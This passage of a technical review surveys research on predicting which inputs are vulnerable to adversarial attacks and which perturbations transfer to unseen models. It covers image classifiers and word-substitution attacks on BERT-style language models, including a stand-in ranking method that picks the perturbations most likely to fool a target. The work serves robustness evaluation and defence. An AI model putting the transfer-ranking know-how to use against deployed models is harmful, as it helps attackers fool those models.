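They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three known models (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and a Wide ResNet as the unseen model:

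1. They attacked each known model on 10,000 images with the fast gradient sign method and recorded the smallest norm that worked.
2. For each known model, they trained a small network to predict from the model's internal encoding of an image whether the image was attackable. They trained a second set of networks to predict whether it was robust.
3. They averaged the three networks' predictions for 10,000 new images and compared the results with direct attacks on the Wide ResNet.

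This test checks whether images that are fragile on some models are also fragile on another. It doesn't transfer perturbations between models, and transfer also depends on how well the models' gradients align.

The table compares the detector with two measures of confidence, one of which comes from the Wide ResNet and would be unavailable to the evaluator. Each score is the highest F1 achieved at any threshold. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the group) with recall (the share of the group that gets flagged).

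| Group to find | Images | Wide ResNet's own confidence | Average confidence of known models | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four models | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust on all four models | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Attackable on the Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
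| Attackable on the Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Robust on the Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| Robust on the Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |

The detector was far better than confidence at finding images that were robust on all four models, but barely better at finding attackable ones. For finding images that were robust on the Wide ResNet, regardless of whether they were robust on the other models, confidence did better than the detector on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100.

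F1 scores also depend on how common the group is. Flagging every image gives an F1 of 2p/(1+p), where p is the group's share of all images, so it would score 0.67 if half the images were attackable. The high scores for attackable images may therefore mean little. By the same formula, at most 1.3% of the CIFAR-100 images were robust on all four models, since otherwise even the worst method would have scored above 0.026. An F1 of 0.565 is a strong result for such a rare group.

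By the same reasoning, at most 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 images were attackable on the Wide ResNet but on none of the known models, which is encouraging for anyone who has to use known models in place of an unseen one.

Raina and Gales then measured perturbation sizes with PGD, which wasn't used to train the detector, and lowered the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The detector was still best at finding images that were robust on all four models. It scored 0.233 on CIFAR-100, against 0.006 for average confidence, but only 0.048 on CIFAR-10. For images attackable on the Wide ResNet, the known models' average confidence scored 0.776 on CIFAR-10, while the Wide ResNet's own confidence scored only 0.694. An evaluator without access to a model may therefore lose little by using the average confidence of other models.

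### Is confidence a poor guide to distance?

Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy for measuring sample distance to a decision boundary". This can be consistent with the correlations of up to 0.61 that Ozbulak and colleagues found between low confidence and transfer, because a moderate correlation is little help in finding a very rare group. If two quantities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.61, the top half by one measure contains 71% of the top half by the other, but the top 1.3% by one contains only about 21% of the top 1.3% by the other.

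Confidence did even worse than that at finding images robust on all four models. One likely reason is that accurate networks give most CIFAR images a confidence close to 100%, so confidence barely distinguishes the most resistant images from the merely easy ones. The logit margin would separate them better, but Raina and Gales didn't test it.

Their "robust" group may also not be the images farthest from the decision boundary. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.39 is about 99/255, and ordinary CIFAR networks rarely keep the same label under a strong direct attack of even 8/255. Many of these images probably resisted only a weak, single-step attack. Ranking images by perturbation size gave much the same order for the Carlini-Wagner attack as for the single-step attack, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.95, but a high correlation across all images doesn't guarantee agreement about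 the top 1%.

So the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that confidence can't identify the few images that resist attack on every model. Confidence was nearly as good as the detector at finding fragile images.

### When attacks disagree about what is fragile

The detector worked with a new attack on images because largely the same images were fragile under different attacks. Attacks on text don't have this overlap. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the experiment with film reviews and tweets, using BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa as the known language models and Electra as the unseen one. The attacks replaced words, and the size of a perturbation was the resulting change in meaning, as measured by language models.

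The detector clearly beat confidence when the experimenters trained and tested it with the same attack, TextFooler. For reviews attackable on all four models, it scored 0.281, against 0.110 for the known models' average confidence. With a different attack, BAE, the detector and both measures of confidence all scored 0.555. The identical scores suggest that no method did better than flagging every review, which would score 0.555 if 38% of the reviews were attackable.

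The rank correlation between the perturbation sizes for the two attacks was 0.03 to 0.17, depending on the model and dataset. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different rules about which words they may replace and with what. On the reviews, four attacks each changed between 61% and 85% of a model's correct predictions, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98% of them. A text that resists one attack is therefore usually vulnerable to another, and testing a score with one attack provides little information about the rest.

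### One hundred test models

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, asked if anyone could predict whether a single perturbed image would fool a particular test model. They trained 100 test models that differed from the source model only in their random starting weights, keeping the design and training data the same. For each source image, they computed 100 perturbations that each moved it just past the source model's decision boundary. They later replaced the test models for handwritten digits with 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees.

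| Test models | Average share of test models fooled | Standard deviation within one source image | Standard deviation over all perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, MNIST digits | 8% | 2 points | 18 points |
| VGG-19 networks, CIFAR-10 | 36% | 19 points | 45 points |
| Random forests, MNIST digits | 74% | 13 points | 37 points |

The share of test models that a perturbation fooled varied much less among perturbations of the same image than across the whole set, so it depended heavily on the source image. On CIFAR-10, this share averaged 36% with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, close to the maximum of 48 possible for that average. Most perturbations must therefore have fooled either nearly all the test models or hardly any. An evaluator who could train several models like the test model should be able to sort many perturbations into these two groups.

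Katzir and Elovici trained two source models that differed only in their random starting weights, and attacked both with identical settings. The matching perturbations had the same outcome on the test models 80% of the time. Agreement was 82% when success required the test model to give the same wrong label as the source model. But most of this agreement came from perturbations that fooled no test model. Without those, agreement fell to 27% for any wrong label and 14% for the same wrong label. Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting whether an example will transfer to an unseen model is practically impossible.

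The lower figures make one source model look less informative than it may have been, because they leave out most of the joint failures, which are also correct predictions. For any wrong label, the two agreement rates imply that the excluded cases made up about 73% of the total. If the remaining agreements were all joint successes, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both perturbations succeed | 7% |
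| Only one succeeds | 20% |
| Neither succeeds | 73% |

In that case, each source model's perturbations would have succeeded 17% of the time overall, and 43% of the time when the matching perturbation from the other source model had succeeded. For the same wrong label, the figures would be 12% and 25%. These are upper estimates, because some of the remaining agreements may have been joint failures. One source model's result is therefore useful evidence about another's, but far from enough to predict the result in a single case. The implied 17% is less than half the average in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the source models or images used.

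The attack made prediction especially hard because it moved each image just past the source model's decision boundary. Perturbations that favored the wrong label by a wider margin would probably have given more consistent results. Results on one kind of model also poorly predict results on a very different kind. The share of convolutional networks that a perturbation fooled had a correlation of only 0.24 with the share of random forests it fooled.

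### Trying the perturbation on stand-ins

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried to rank perturbed images by their chance of success instead of predicting each outcome. They computed a perturbation on a source model, gave the perturbed image to three stand-ins, and calculated

score = average of (1 − the stand-in's probability for the correct label)

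If the three stand-ins assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 to the correct label, the score is the average, 0.5. Counting how many stand-ins changed their label would allow only four scores, so many images would tie.

In the first-order account, confidence in the source image reflects only the starting margin. The stand-ins' probabilities for the perturbed image also reflect how steeply the margin changes with the input and how well the perturbation is aimed on models that were not used to compute it.

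Levy and colleagues tested 100 combinations of source model, test model and dataset, using five network designs on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and road signs. They limited perturbations to 4/255, or 1/255 on CIFAR-10, and removed images that were misclassified before any perturbation. The stand-in models had different designs from the test model, except that a vision transformer could stand in for one of a different size.

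They report that ranking raised success from about 20% to near the upper bound, which is the result of ranking with access to the test model. For example, PGD perturbations from a ResNet-18 changed the labels of 19.6% of ImageNet images on a Swin transformer. The published rates for the top 5%, 10% and 20% of the ranking give these rates for separate groups:

| Position in the ranking | Labels changed |
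|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 95% |
| Next 5% | 81% |
| Next 10% | 62% |
| Remaining 80% | 6% |

An evaluator could therefore have predicted that the remaining 80% would keep their labels and been right about 94% of the time.

The source model's confidence in the source image did much worse. It and a related measure, based on how much random noise changes that confidence, produced a useful ranking in only 45 of the 100 combinations, and only for choosing a single image. This is hard to reconcile with Ozbulak and colleagues' finding that the images with the smallest margins transferred far more often than the rest. Levy and colleagues believe that the earlier study used the test model's softmax output. If so, the source model's confidence should do worse, though perhaps not this much worse.

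The ranking was least reliable for road signs, where some groups seem to have contained only two or three images. Ranking different perturbations of the same image helped less than ranking different images, which is expected if much of the variation comes from the source image.

The predictors compare as follows:

| Predictor | Cost for each new image | What the tests found | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
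| One source model's confidence | One pass | Often no useful ranking | Levy and colleagues |
| Average confidence of three models | Three passes | Nearly as good as the detector for fragile images, poor for images robust on every model | Raina and Gales |
| Learned detector | Three passes, after attacks on 10,000 images for each known model | Best for images robust on every model, but no better than confidence for finding fragile texts under a new attack | Raina and Gales |
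| Three stand-ins | One attack and three passes | Close to the best possible ranking on most datasets | Levy and colleagues |

Nobody seems to have compared all four on the same images and test models. The detector's results come from direct attacks and the stand-ins' from transferred ones, so the table can't show which is better. For transferred perturbations, the evidence is strongest for the stand-ins.

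### Why a ranking works when single predictions fail

Suppose 1,000 perturbed images fall into three groups, and an evaluator knows each group's exact chance of a label change on the unseen model:

| Chance of a label change | Images | Labels changed, on average | Wrong predictions, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 30 |

Images in the highest group are 18 times as likely to change labels as those in the lowest, so the ranking works very well at its extremes. But even the best possible yes-or-no predictions are wrong for 190 of the 1,000 images. Predicting that no label will change is wrong for 270, so knowing the chances perfectly raises accuracy only from 73% to 81%. Most of the errors come from the middle group, where predictions are right only half the time.

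The findings of Katzir and Elovici and those of Levy and colleagues can both be right, because Katzir and Elovici wanted near certainty about individual cases, while Levy and colleagues measured success at the top of a ranking. Averaging over three stand-in models also removes some of the random variation in training that made Katzir and Elovici's two source models disagree.

Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from not knowing which kind of weakness a perturbation exploits. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that add or remove fragile patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which do neither. Different models may learn the same patterns from similar data, but a bug in one model may not exist in another. The source model's confidence can't be used to tell which kind of weakness a perturbation exploits, but testing the perturbation on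 stand-in models gives at least some indication.

### What a defender can do with a score

A defender usually has access to the test model and can read its logit margins directly. The simplest way to use them is to flag predictions with small margins and send those to a person or a slower check. This works best in the adversarially trained models that *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* found to be margin-consistent. The defender should set the threshold using attacks on their own model, because the scale of the logits differs between networks.

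Researchers can also use scores to choose the weakest images for training and testing. Raina and Gales used their detector to choose images for adversarial training, and achieved competitive gains in robustness while attacking only 40% of the available images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the logit margin as a common measure for selecting images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) selects training images for a robustness audit by their margin, or by an estimate of the smallest margin that a perturbation of a given size could leave. The estimate also accounts for how steeply the margin falls as the image is perturbed, so it can identify an image whose margin is fairly large but would shrink quickly.

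Cox and Bunzel argue that transfer tests cannot feasibly cover every possible attack and source model, and recommend using at least three source models, preferably five or more. Levy and colleagues recommend testing a model on the perturbed images ranked most likely to transfer, instead of averaging over all images. In the ResNet-18 example, the average was 19.6%, but 95% of labels changed in one group of images.

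A high value for any of these scores means only that similar images have usually kept their labels under the attacks tested. Unlike a guaranteed radius, it can't certify that an image is safe.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use a score that takes little compute to approve predictions. They choose its threshold on a separate set of images so that false approvals, where the method approves a prediction that a perturbation has changed, stay below a chosen rate. The calculation allows for the worst perturbation up to a given norm, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a particular attack.

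They tested it on ImageNet with perturbations of L2 norm up to 0.14. The standard certificate they compared it with, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of each image:

| Method | Predictions approved | Passes per image, including the label | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each approved image |
| Cheap score alone | 56.1% | 51 | On average over images |
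| Cheap score, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | On average over images |

The permitted rate of false approvals was 5%, and the measured rate was 2.29%. The 5% is a share of all images, not just the approved ones, so with 56.1% approved, up to 8.9% of the approved predictions could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

The guarantee also does not apply to any particular image or class, and it holds only if the original images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. An attacker who can choose which images to submit may submit mostly images that the score wrongly approves, which could raise the rate of false approvals far above 5%.
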